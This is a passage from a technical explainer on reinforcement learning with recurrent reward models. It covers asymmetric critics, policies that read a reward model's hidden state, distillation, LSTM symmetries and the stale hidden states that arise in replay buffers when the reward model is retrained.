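Only training requires a critic, so a designer can give the hidden state to the critic and leave it out of the policy's input. This arrangement, called asymmetric actor-critic, is common in robotics, where a simulator provides the exact position of every object but the finished robot has only its camera.

In the corridor, a memoryless policy can be trained with a critic that sees the cell, the key and the number of steps left. Aliasing no longer distorts this critic's values, so the policy gets the right gradient and can reach a return of 0.88, the best possible without memory. The policy needs its own memory to reach the full return of 3.

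Once the policy has a memory, the critic has to take it into account. Suppose each move in the corridor fails with probability 0.1, and the policy's memory records only whether it has already tried to go left from S. If it hasn't, it goes left, and from the start of the episode it earns about 2.5 on average. If it has tried and the move failed, it goes right without the key and earns nothing. In both situations the cell is S and the key is missing, so a critic that is given only the cell and the key has to average two very different values. A step counter would distinguish the two situations here, but not for every policy.

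Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that a critic needs only the full state and the policy's memory. The memory determines the probabilities of the next action. The state and that action determine the probabilities of the next state, which produces the next observation. The old memory, the action and the new observation determine the new memory. The same holds at every later step, so nothing else about the history affects the return, and the critic's values lead to an unbiased gradient. When the reward model has memory, the full state is the environment's state s together with the reward model's memory h, so the critic's input is (s, h, z), where z is the policy's memory.

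Earlier unbiased critics used a second recurrent network to read the whole history. Reusing the policy's memory removes the need for that network. Letting the critic's error signal change the memory is known to make training unstable, so the code blocks the signal where the memory enters the critic.

Kar and colleagues leave open how to build an efficient critic for ASMPG, because in their general setting the value can depend on the entire history. This result also helps with that problem when the reward model's hidden state is available and does not affect the environment. The value then depends only on s, h and z, and a critic could reduce the noise in their gradient estimates.

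Louette and colleagues tested their critic on a simulated drone that has to catch another drone within ten seconds. The pursuer has a camera, and its critic also receives both drones' positions and which of four behaviours the other drone follows. Over 20 seeds per variant, the pursuer learned faster with the new critic than with the one that had its own recurrent network. Although a critic that receives the state without the policy's memory is biased in theory, the new critic had only a slight advantage over it, which appeared in the arena with a wall that could hide the other drone.

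*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why showing the critic the state speeds up learning. It compares error bounds for two versions of the same algorithm, one with a critic that sees only the agent's memory and one with a critic that also sees the state. Only the first bound contains terms for aliasing, which measure how much worse the agent's memory is than the full history for inferring the true state. The comparison suggests that asymmetric critics help most when the policy's memory leaves out a lot. It covers only critics and policies built from fixed features, not deep networks.

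### Using the whole history as the state

The policy could receive the complete history instead of a summary. But a learner that treats every history as a separate state cannot apply what it learns after one history to any other. According to Kausik and colleagues, the difficulty of learning this way scales as (SA)^Ω(H), so it grows exponentially with the episode length H. In the corridor, (SA)ᴴ gives 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences, although many of them involve impossible moves. Doubling the episode to 12 steps raises the figure to about 2.2 billion.

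A policy that ignores the history can earn less reward than one that remembers it. In one example, a light shows red at the first step and then red or green at random. The agent earns 1 at the end if it pressed one button until green first appeared and another button from then on. A policy with memory can succeed in every episode, but one that sees only the current colour and the time step can succeed in at most three quarters of them, because it cannot tell whether green has already appeared. Any algorithm restricted to such policies keeps losing at least a quarter of the achievable reward, however long it trains.

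Kausik and colleagues' alternative uses the fact that the transitions are Markovian even though the rewards are not. Their algorithm POR-UCRL estimates the transition probabilities once for each state and action, and separately fits a reward function that may depend on the history. In each episode it follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable transitions and rewards that the data still allow. Over T episodes its regret is at most of the order of

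( pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C) ) √T,

ignoring logarithms. Here p is the number of steps per episode at which the agent gets feedback, and the sum runs over those steps. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions and is polynomial. The second is the cost of learning the reward. Roughly, d_E measures how many different examples the learner may need before it can predict the rest, and d_C measures how many different reward functions are possible.

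The second term can still be exponential. For example, suppose a lock has four digits with ten options each, and the agent gets a click after each digit if the combination so far is correct. By listening for the clicks, the agent can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 tries if the clicks are reliable. POR-UCRL learns the reward for each step separately, so its guarantee doesn't benefit from this structure, and d_E for the last digit is at least 10,000.

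An algorithm called GOLF does better here, even though it uses the whole history as the state. It learns action values that must each be consistent with the value at the next step, which connects what the agent learns about successive digits. To prove this advantage, Kausik and colleagues define a new measure, d_HABE, of how hard it is to correct the errors at one step once the errors at earlier steps are small. For the lock, d_HABE is 10, whereas the older measure is at least 9,998. If the only feedback is whether the whole combination was right, given at the end, every algorithm needs exponentially many attempts.

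These guarantees concern an agent that must discover the reward while learning to act. An agent with a trained recurrent reward model already has the summary h, so it does not need to search histories for one. The lock example is still relevant because useful rewards at intermediate steps make the policy's task much easier than a single reward at the end. Kausik and colleagues also advise using one network for the action values at all steps, because separate networks would lose the connection between steps that the example depends on.

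### Language models and shortened contexts

A language model usually receives the whole history already, because each action is a token (a word or part of a word) and the state is the text so far. If a deterministic reward model takes the same text as input, its hidden state is a function of that text. Adding the hidden state to the policy's input would then provide no new information, though it might reduce the computation the policy has to do. Some things that affect a human reader, such as their mood before the conversation began, are not in the text, and neither the policy nor the reward model can recover them from it.

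The policy can lose part of the history if the software shortens its context, for example by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. If the reward model still receives the full conversation, the reward may then depend on text the policy no longer has. Kar and colleagues give the example of a user who says "yes", which makes sense only given the earlier conversation. They suggest that a chatbot could keep a structured state that records the user's intent, the things already mentioned and the status of the dialogue. The policy would lose nothing only if such a summary preserved every earlier detail that can still change the best response. Giving the reward model the same shortened context would also remove the mismatch, but then the reward could no longer depend on the missing text.

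### What has to run after training

Unlike an ordinary policy, a policy that reads the reward model's hidden state h still needs the reward model after training, to keep updating h.

| Policy | What has to run in use |
|---|---|
| Reads the hidden state | The policy and the reward model's update function |
| Reads a reward machine's node | The policy, the automaton and the code that detects its events |
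| Has its own memory | The policy |
| Trained with a critic that sees the hidden state | The policy |

Running the update function requires all of its inputs, but not the layers that output the reward. A small LSTM that reads the same state as the policy adds little computation. A large reward model that reads video may be too slow to run at every step. If a robot runs much longer than its training episodes without a reset, h may take values that the policy was not trained on.

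In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each goal, and a utility function combines their totals. As with risk-sensitive objectives, the policy often has to read the accumulated rewards along with the environment state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that such a policy still needs rewards after deployment, even if it is no longer being trained. Supplying them can be impractical for a robot whose rewards came from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment in the laboratory. The obvious substitute is a reward model that predicts the missing rewards.

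In their example of what can go wrong, the utility is the smaller of two reward totals, so the agent should keep the totals balanced. The agent first chooses between a safe route, which always gives (3, 3), and a risky one. On the risky route, it receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then chooses to add either (4, 0) or (0, 4).

| Rewards in training | Rewards in use | Average utility |
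|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 |
| True | Predicted | 2 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 3 |

An agent that sees its true rewards takes the risky route and then adds whichever reward is missing. It ends with (4, 4) every time, for a utility of 4. If the same policy runs on predicted rewards, it still takes the risky route, but the reward model predicts the average, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent received. The policy was never trained on this input, and no policy could determine from it which reward is missing. Half the episodes end with (4, 4) and half with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for an average utility of 2.

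An agent that trains with the predicted rewards learns that the risky route leads to a utility of 2, so it takes the safe route, which has a utility of 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the reward model if the true rewards won't be available later. This advice can fail if the predictions also replace the true rewards in the utility that the agent maximises. If the risky route ended after its first reward, its true utility would always be 0, but its predicted total of (2, 2) would have a utility of 2, and the agent would prefer it to a safe route worth 1. The agent avoids this error if its policy takes the predictions as input but still trains on the true utility.

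The loss in Vamplew and Foale's example comes from random rewards, which the agent's states and actions do not determine. It does not arise when the same deterministic reward model runs in training and in use, because the policy then receives the same hidden state h after the same history. This requires the update function to have the same weights and inputs in both phases. If the function relied on a laboratory sensor that the robot doesn't have, the designer would face the problem that Vamplew and Foale describe.

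### Distilling the policy into one with its own memory

A designer can train two policies to get the easier training without depending on the reward model later. The teacher policy reads the environment state and the reward model's hidden state. The student is a recurrent policy that sees only the environment state and its own past actions. The DAgger algorithm runs the student, computes the action the teacher would have taken at each step the student visited, and trains the student to copy those actions. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes as well as along the teacher's usual path.

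In the corridor, a memoryless student could not copy the teacher, because the teacher's answer in S depends on whether the agent has the key. A recurrent student can match the teacher exactly, because the cells it has visited determine whether it has the key. The same holds for any deterministic hidden state if the student has enough capacity and training.

This guarantee fails when rewards are random. In Vamplew and Foale's example, a teacher that sees the true rewards takes the risky route. A student that can't see them would copy that choice, then have to guess and earn 2 on average, when it could have earned 3 on the safe route. Lambrechts and colleagues note more generally that imitating a better-informed policy can be suboptimal. Some methods restrict the teacher so that the student can follow it successfully.

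Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, used DAgger to train a student that needs no rewards in use. Their teacher was a recurrent policy that saw only past rewards and actions, so it could work in a new environment with a completely different camera view. Compared with a policy that saw the state, the teacher earned 95% as much reward when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% in a car-racing game. The student learned to act from the new camera images much faster than it would have from scratch. It acted on its current observation alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well distillation can transfer a memory.

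The teacher could not learn effectively from its history of rewards and actions alone, so Byrd and colleagues added a penalty for differing from an expert that saw the full observation. A designer could likewise combine reinforcement learning of a recurrent policy with a penalty for differing from an expert policy that reads h. The penalty would directly guide the recurrent policy on when its memory should change its action, which may take a long time to learn from rewards alone.

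## Why retraining the reward model changes what its hidden state means

So far the reward model has been frozen while the policy trained, but developers often keep updating it because an improving policy starts to do things that the original labels didn't cover. If the reward model is memoryless, an update changes only the rewards. Updating a recurrent one can also change how the hidden state responds to events (its dynamics) and which numbers stand for which memories (its coordinates), and a policy that reads the hidden state depends on both.

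### Three updates in the corridor

The best corridor policy earns 3 by fetching the key and then staying in T. Each update in this table changes only one part of the reward model.

| What changes | The update | Old policy's return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | T pays 0.5, with or without the key | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Dynamics | Pushing against the wall in T loses the key | 0 | 2 |
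| Coordinates | The numbers for "key" and "no key" trade places | 0 | 3 |

The policy's inputs mean the same thing after the rewards change as they did before. The agent only has to learn that the detour to K is no longer worthwhile.

After the change in dynamics, the agent reaches T with the key at step 3 and pushes against the wall. Each step's reward depends on the updated hidden state, so the agent loses the key before it earns anything and has no time to fetch another. The best policy now moves back and forth between T and S and earns 1 at steps 3 and 5. The product MDP's transitions have changed, so the agent's experience of what follows each pair (s, h) is partly out of date.

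For the change in coordinates, suppose model A encodes "no key" as −1 and "key" as +1, while model B reverses the signs. A policy trained with model A goes left from S when h is negative and right when h is positive. With model B, h starts at +1, so the agent goes right at once and spends five steps in T without the key. Its return falls from 3 to 0. A critic trained with model A also wrongly values the starting position at 5 instead of 3.

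Models A and B give the same reward to every trajectory, so they score the same on any test of accuracy. The task is also unchanged, and a policy that reversed the sign of its input would earn 3 again.

### Every hidden state has equivalent versions

The same construction works for any invertible map φ, meaning a function that turns each hidden vector h into another vector and that another function can undo. Take a reward model with reward function R, update function δ and starting value h₀, and define a second model by

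h̃₀ = φ(h₀), δ̃(h̃, s, a) = φ(δ(φ⁻¹(h̃), s, a)), R̃(s, a, h̃) = R(s, a, φ⁻¹(h̃)).

The second model converts its hidden state into the first model's coordinates, applies the first model's rule, and converts the result back. If h̃ₜ = φ(hₜ) at one step, then h̃ₜ₊₁ = φ(hₜ₊₁) at the next, and the two models give the same reward. This relation between the hidden states holds at the start of the episode, so it holds throughout. In the corridor, φ(h) = −h.

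A given neural network design may not be able to represent all of these equivalents, but it can always represent some. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that rearranging a network's units gives an equivalent network with any activation function. Flipping a unit's sign also does so when the activation function is odd, like tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). An LSTM allows both changes exactly.

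Let x be the LSTM's input and y its output vector. The network computes its gates and new content as

i = σ(Wᵢx + Uᵢy + bᵢ), and f and o in the same way with their own weights,

g = tanh(W_g x + U_g y + b_g),

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. To flip unit j, reverse the signs of row j in W_g and U_g and of entry j in b_g. This turns gⱼ into −gⱼ, because tanh is odd. Then reverse column j in all four U matrices, so that the flipped output has the same effect on the gates and on g as before. (The entry of U_g in row j and column j flips twice and stays the same.) Finally, reverse the unit's starting values and the weights through which the output layers read it. The update of the cell vector c, given earlier, then produces

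fⱼ(−cⱼ) + iⱼ(−gⱼ) = −c′ⱼ,

and the new output is oⱼ tanh(−c′ⱼ) = −y′ⱼ. Every other unit is unchanged, and so is the reward.

Rearranging units instead requires applying the same reordering to the rows of all eight weight matrices, the bias vectors, the columns of the four U matrices, and the columns of the next layer's input weights. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists all of these. The starting values need the same reordering.

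Together, the two operations give an LSTM with n units 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions. That is eight versions for two units, as in Early and colleagues' reward models, and more than 10¹⁰⁸ for 64 units. A policy trained on the hidden state of one version will generally respond incorrectly to the hidden states of the others.

Other maps, such as rotations that mix several units, are usually not exact symmetries of a tanh network, because tanh acts on each unit separately. But training can produce networks that have very different weights but behave almost identically. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) deleted groups of connections from a simple 72-unit recurrent network that repeats a sequence from memory. Deleting one group left accuracy at 1.00, while deleting another lowered it to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.5). The distance between a reward model's old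 and new weights is therefore a poor guide to how much an update changed its behaviour.

### A bound on the change in value

We can match the coordinates of the old and new reward models by running both on the same trajectories, finding the invertible map that best carries the new hidden states onto the old ones, and rewriting the new model in the old coordinates. A "fixed policy" is then the same function of (s, h) in those coordinates, and we can bound how much its value can change.

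Let V₁ and V₂ be the policy's values under the old and new models. The bound uses three quantities:

- ε_r is the largest change in the reward for the same s, h and a. It includes any effect that a changed update function has on the reward within the step.
- ε_δ is the largest distance between the old and new models' next hidden states, again for the same s, h and a.
- L is the sensitivity of V₁ to the hidden state. Moving h by a distance d changes V₁ by at most Ld.

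Let Δ be the largest difference between V₁ and V₂ at any pair (s, h). From a given pair, the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities under both models. The environment also moves to each s′ with the same probability, because the hidden state only watches. The values can therefore differ only through the immediate reward, by at most ε_r, and through the discounted value of the next pair. The old model's next hidden state is h₁′ and the new model's is h₂′, so

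|V₁(s′, h₁′) − V₂(s′, h₂′)| ≤ |V₁(s′, h₁′) − V₁(s′, h₂′)| + |V₁(s′, h₂′) − V₂(s′, h₂′)| ≤ Lε_δ + Δ.

Hence Δ ≤ ε_r + γ(Lε_δ + Δ), which rearranges to

Δ ≤ (ε_r + γLε_δ) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01, ε_δ = 0.02 and L = 5, the bound is (0.01 + 0.09)/0.1 = 1. Nine tenths of it comes from the hidden state, even though the hidden state moved by only 0.02.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which compares one policy in two MDPs with different rewards and transitions, the setting of *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). The usual lemma compares the probabilities of each next state, which would be useless here because it treats two deterministic updates that land 0.001 apart as completely different outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart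 the outcomes are, and multiplies it by the sensitivity of the value. It also averages the errors over the situations the policy visits, so errors in situations it never visits have no effect.

The bound assumes a discounted task and a finite L. If the starting hidden state also moves by a distance d, the change in value at the start can be larger by Ld. The assumption about L fails for policies that switch abruptly. For example, the corridor policy changes direction at h = 0, so its value jumps there and no finite L works. The jump doesn't matter while the stored numbers stay close to −1 and +1, but if the model stored "key" as 0.01, a tiny shift could make the policy lose the whole return.

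The bound also doesn't compare the old policy with the best policy for the new model. But if the old policy was optimal before the update and the bound holds for both policies, the old policy falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the bound.

Without the alignment, the bound is useless. The reward for T with h = +1 is 1 under model A and 0 under model B, so ε_r is 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 10, which is the highest possible return.

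### Equal rewards do not guarantee the same memory

An update that changes the rewards only slightly can still change the hidden state a lot, even after the old and new states are aligned. A developer can easily measure the change in rewards, but can't infer from a small one that the hidden state also changed little.

Suppose the old model records whether the agent has the key (1 if so, 0 if not), and the new one counts the steps the agent has spent in K. Both reward treasure if the stored number is at least 1, so they give every trajectory the same rewards. But if the agent stays in K for three steps, the old model stores 1 and the new one stores 3. No invertible map connects their hidden states, because the old model's 1 corresponds to many counts in the new one. Here ε_r is 0 and ε_δ is at least 1. A policy network that has only received 0 and 1 may behave unpredictably when it receives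 3.

If the retrained reward model gives the same rewards as the old one after every possible history, both hidden states contain at least the smallest summary of the history that is sufficient to determine those rewards. The new hidden state therefore still has the information the policy needs, but it may store that information in a different form.

The hidden state can also contain information that the output layers ignore, such as a copy of the agent's position. A policy could learn to rely on that copy. If retraining the reward model removed it, the policy's behaviour might change even if the rewards stayed the same.

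Training adds another gap because it checks returns only on trajectories in the dataset. In the corridor, the key doesn't affect the reward in K or S, so if few training trajectories reach T, the model can store information about the key poorly with almost no increase in its error.

### Retraining from scratch

Some developers retrain the reward model from new random weights whenever they have more labels. Standard random initialisation and common training algorithms treat all units alike and favour neither sign, so a two-unit LSTM is equally likely to end up as any of its eight equivalent versions. Even if every training run found the same solution apart from these symmetries, the policy would have only a one in eight chance of receiving the hidden state in the coordinates it was trained on. In the corridor, where the hidden state is a single number, the chance is one in two, and the old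 policy's average return after retraining would be 1.5.

Separate training runs also differ in ways that a change of coordinates doesn't remove. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 50 recurrent networks from different random weights on each of four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels. They stopped training when the networks reached similar errors, then compared the dynamics of each pair after aligning them with the best possible rotation or reflection. The distances between networks were on average about ten times larger than the noise floor, which they measured by comparing two halves of the data from a single network.

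Some of that distance may still come from coordinates, since rotations and reflections cannot undo stretching. But a change of coordinates cannot explain why the networks also behaved differently on trials with twice the length or delay used in training. Two reward models with equal training error could likewise disagree about a robot that runs for longer than the labelled trajectories. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics, as did wider networks when Huang and colleagues controlled for how strongly training reshaped them. Most of the networks were simple tanh networks, although a small test with GRUs confirmed the effect of task difficulty.

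Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found more agreement. They trained 2,880 networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network has to remember three separate bits, much like three keys. The arrangement of the hidden states depended on the type of network and its activation function, even after a linear map had aligned the states of each pair of networks. But the networks mostly shared an underlying structure. A typical network had eight stable states, one for each combination of bits, with similar routes between them.

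This suggests that retrained reward models will often store a simple fact like the key in a similar way but in different places. This isn't guaranteed, though. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions.

How similar two networks' hidden states appear also depends on the measure used. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds. By one measure, the seventh layer of one copy was further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer in its own copy. By another measure, the two seventh layers were similar. Most such measures ignore rotations or more general linear maps, so they understate how much the input changes for a policy, which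 receives the raw numbers.

### Updating from the old weights

A warm start continues training from the reward model's current weights, so the hidden state begins in the coordinates the policy has learned to use. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) supports the idea that short updates preserve these coordinates. It found that networks' internal representations barely changed when they adapted to a new task through a brief run of training. Similarity scores between networks trained from different random seeds were well below 1. These networks were not recurrent.

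Many small updates can still add up to a large change. Let k be −1 without the key and +1 with it, and suppose the reward model stores two numbers,

h = (k cos θ, k sin θ).

The reward function recovers k by multiplying the first number by cos θ and the second by sin θ, then adding the results, since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The policy reads only the sign of the first number. Training starts with θ = 0, and each update adds one degree. This moves the hidden state by less than 0.02 and never changes a reward, so the training loss does not push θ back toward 0.

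For 89 updates the policy earns 3. At 90 degrees the first number is 0 with or without the key, and from the 91st update onwards its sign is reversed and the policy earns 0. If the policy kept training, it could follow the rotation by gradually relying more on the second number. If developers leave it alone for 90 updates, it fails suddenly, with no earlier drop in reward.

Real drift is unlikely to be so steady. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which random training noise makes representations drift a distance that typically grows as the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps typically move the representation ten times as far.

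*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) measured how a language model's representations change during reinforcement learning, where training continues from existing weights. It located a direction in the hidden states that separates reasoning from memorisation, then located it again after training. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space have a cosine near 0, so the old direction was still informative, but it would be an unreliable input for a policy. The cosine similarity between hidden states before and after training was 0.99 in the first layer but only 0.49 in layer 28.

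*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also found the largest changes near the output. Over training, the overlap between the features active in the model and those active in the original fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. These results come from transformers trained much more heavily than a small reward model might need to be for a few new labels, so they show only that a warm start doesn't prevent a representation from changing.

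None of these studies follows the hidden state of a recurrent reward model from one update to the next. Early and colleagues trained their reward models either on a fixed dataset or after a single round of reinforcement learning, and left repeated rounds to future work. However, they trained ten copies of each reward model on the tasks in the square, and one agent with each copy. Running each agent with another agent's copy would directly measure how much return a policy loses when the reward model is equally well trained but has a different hidden state, and would require no further training.

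## Keeping reinforcement learning stable while the reward model is updated

Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning and SAC reuse old experience. If the policy reads a recurrent reward model's hidden state, the stored experience includes hidden states, which can become out of date whenever the reward model is updated. Developers can update the stored data by running the new reward model over each old episode from the beginning. Even then, the policy and its value function still have to adapt to the new hidden states.

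### What an update does to stored experience

Online reward learning proceeds in rounds. The agent acts for a while and stores its experience in a replay buffer. People or a program label some of the new behaviour, and developers retrain the reward model with the extra labels. The agent then continues training on a mixture of old and new experience.

A stored transition has six parts: the environment state s, the hidden state h, the action a, the reward r, and the next states s′ and h′. Updating the reward model cannot invalidate s, a and s′, because the hidden state doesn't affect the environment. But the old reward model produced r, h and h′, so an update can make them stale. If h is stale, Q-learning adjusts the wrong estimate. If r or h′ is stale, or the value function still reflects the old model, Q-learning uses the wrong target.

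Suppose the corridor's reward model changes from model A to model B from the last section. Both give the same rewards, but A stores "key" as +1 and B stores it as −1. An old visit to T with the key appears in the buffer as (T, +1) with a reward of 1, while a new visit without the key appears as (T, +1) with a reward of 0. If the agent has the key on half its visits to T and a fraction f of the buffer is old, the average reward is f at (T, +1) and 1 − f at (T, −1), whereas the correct rewards under model B are 0 and 1.

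When half the buffer is old, both averages are 0.5, and the learner can no longer use h to predict whether T is worth visiting. Stale hidden states thus bring back the aliasing that the hidden state was supposed to remove. When more than half is old, the learner prefers to visit T without the key. If the buffer holds a million steps and gains 20,000 new ones per round, replacing half of it takes 25 rounds. Correcting the rewards would not help because they are all already correct.

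### Why the new model has to start from the beginning

*PEBBLE* (2021) introduced an off-policy method that relabels all stored experience with new rewards each time the reward model is updated. The reward model learns from comparisons and has no memory. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs, agents learned much better with relabelling than without it.

A memoryless reward model can relabel transitions in any order because each reward depends only on s and a. A recurrent model also needs hₜ, which it computes from hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁, and so on back to h₀. To relabel step 500 of an episode, the updated model therefore has to process the 500 steps before it.

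There is a shortcut, which is to give the stored h to the new model and run it for a single step:

h′ = δ_new(h, s, a) and r = R_new(s, a, h′).

Like the counterfactual updates for reward machines, this gives a valid transition of the new product MDP. In the corridor, the stored visit to (T, +1) would get a reward of 0, which is the correct reward under model B for standing in T without the key.

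The new model may never produce the stored vector. Suppose an update rotates the vector for "key" from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the vector for "no key" from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). The new reward function uses only the second number, which is 0 in both old vectors and so indicates neither "key" nor "no key". The learner would then practise on situations that never arise, without any data on the ones that do.

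Rerunning the model requires complete episodes. Many replay buffers delete the oldest transitions one at a time, so the oldest episode loses its beginning. If the buffer has dropped steps 0 and 1 of the best corridor episode, a rerun from step 2 misses the visit to K and gives the treasure a reward of 0. Deleting whole episodes avoids this.

### The cost of refreshing a buffer

Refreshing a buffer of 1,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, takes a million evaluations of the reward model, as many as a memoryless model would need. A recurrent model has to process the steps of each episode in order, but it can process all the episodes in parallel. The refresh therefore takes 1,000 batches run one after another, each containing one step from every episode.

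An LSTM with 30 inputs and 64 units has 4 × 64 × (30 + 64) = 24,064 weights, not counting biases, so a refresh takes about 24 billion multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do them in well under a second, although moving the data adds time.

Frequent updates multiply the computation. With new feedback every 20,000 steps, a rate that *PEBBLE* uses, a run of a million steps has 50 updates. The buffer grows from 20,000 steps to a million, so refreshing it at every update takes 25.5 million evaluations in total. That is still little compute for the small LSTM, but a large video model that takes 10 milliseconds per step would need about 71 hours without batching.

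Recomputing hidden states only for the transitions that the learner samples would take more computation than refreshing the whole buffer once. A randomly chosen step has about 500 steps before it, so a batch of 256 would need about 128,000 evaluations. Over 20,000 training batches, this comes to 2.56 billion evaluations, compared with at most a million for the refresh.

### Stale memories in recurrent policies

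Early and colleagues did not test repeated rounds, but recurrent policies provide some evidence about stale hidden states, because their hidden states also go out of date when stored in replay buffers.

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, studies this problem with an agent called R2D2. Many copies of the agent collect experience with slightly outdated weights, and a learner replays it in sequences of 80 steps. The learner's weights have changed by the time it replays a sequence, so the memory vector stored at the start of that sequence differs from the one the current network would produce.

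The simplest alternative is to start every sequence with an empty memory, which loses everything that happened earlier. R2D2 can instead start from the stored vector. It can also use a burn-in, where the network processes the first 20 or 40 steps to update its memory without learning from them, then learns from the steps that follow. Kapturowski and colleagues report that the resulting agent quadrupled the previous best result on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. The agent also differed from its predecessors in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to fixing stale memories.

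A burn-in works well if the memory fades, but it helps less the older and more lasting the memory is. If each update shrinks an error in the hidden state to 90% of its size, 40 steps shrink it to about 1.5%. But if a reward model has to remember the key until the end of the episode, that memory must not fade, and an error in it won't fade either. In the corridor, if a burn-in starts in S with model A's +1 for "key", the hidden state will mean "no key" under model B until the agent next visits K.

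R2D2's problem is also milder because training adjusts the memory together with the layers that read it, for the same objective. When developers retrain a reward model, its training objective doesn't depend on whether the policy can still read the hidden state.

### When a learned automaton changes

A closer parallel is work on reward machines that an agent must infer during training. The policy takes the machine's node as part of its input, and a new machine can have different nodes.

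In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) start with a guess at the reward machine and run Q-learning with a separate table of action values for each node. Whenever an episode's rewards contradict the machine, their algorithm stores the episode and infers the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes. In the basic version, the agent then relearns its action values from scratch.

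A refined version collects contradictions for a fixed number of episodes before it infers a new machine, and it keeps some of the action values. It treats an old node and a new node as equivalent if, starting from those nodes, both machines give the same rewards for every possible sequence of events. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent nodes have the same optimal action values, so the agent can copy the old node's table of action values to the new node. Renumbering the nodes causes no harm because the method ignores their names.

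The test for equivalence is so strict that a tiny change to a reward late in the task can erase every table, even when the old values would have been almost right. Suppose an update to the corridor's machine gives 0.1 for each step in T without the key. The "key" node keeps its table, because an agent with the key never loses it and its future rewards are unchanged. The "no key" node starts again. If the update instead lowers the reward with the key from 1 to 0.9, both nodes start again, because an agent without the key can still fetch it.

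In one task, a car must reach a destination and stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, except when it is on a priority road. The refined algorithm found optimal policies within 100,000 steps. The baseline, Q-learning with a list of the events encountered so far, stayed near zero for two million steps. The meaning of this list never changes, but it records too little. On two sets of grid-world tasks, the refined algorithm reached the optimum within 150,000 and 400,000 steps, while the baseline reached 60% and 50% of it in somewhat longer runs.

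These results show that an agent can learn through a series of sudden changes in its memory, but not how much the copied tables helped, because the experiments do not compare copying with starting again. The proof of convergence also requires very long episodes. For an environment with M states and a machine with N nodes, the required length is 2ᴹ⁺¹(N + 1) − 1 steps. With two nodes, that is 47 steps for the corridor and about 2 × 10³³ for a grid of 108 cells, whereas the experiments on such a grid used episodes of 1,000 steps.

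When Gaon and Brafman's algorithm learns a new automaton to use as memory, it resets the Q-learning values, recomputes which node the automaton is in at each step of the stored episodes, and trains on the result. In a task where a robot has to clean up stains before picking fruit, this version did worse than one based on R-max, an algorithm that estimates the environment's transition probabilities. They think replaying the latest 50,000 stored episodes biased the policy towards the mediocre behaviour in them. The R-max version kept its transition estimates because the new automaton didn't affect them, so it didn't need to sample the transitions again.

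In both studies the rewards came from the environment and never changed, so only the memory had to be recomputed. The agents also used tables, where resetting one node doesn't affect the others. A neural network shares its weights across all hidden states, so learning new values for some of them can change the values of the rest.

### Giving the memory a standard form

Another way to deal with renumbered nodes is to number them by a fixed rule. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) have the agent learn a new automaton whenever it produces a sequence of events that the current one doesn't recognise. The longer *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a standard numbering. Nodes are numbered as a breadth-first search from the initial node first reaches them, and event labels determine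 the order in which neighbours are visited. Two automata that differ only in their numbering therefore become identical.

The rule was meant to speed up the search for an automaton, but it would also protect a policy that takes node numbers as input. It offers less protection against real changes to the automaton. If an update adds a node near the start, many later nodes get new numbers even though their roles are the same.

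A designer could do something similar with an LSTM by flipping the sign of each unit whose chosen weight is negative, then sorting the units by that weight. This would remove the symmetries described in the last section. But if a chosen weight drifts from 0.01 to −0.01, the rule flips the unit, and the policy's input changes suddenly even though the reward model has barely changed.

The subgoal method also stores some skills under the event they aim for instead of the node that calls for them, so a skill for reaching a coffee machine stays useful when the nodes change. A policy that reads an unlabelled LSTM vector has no such stable names.

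### Learning alongside a moving memory

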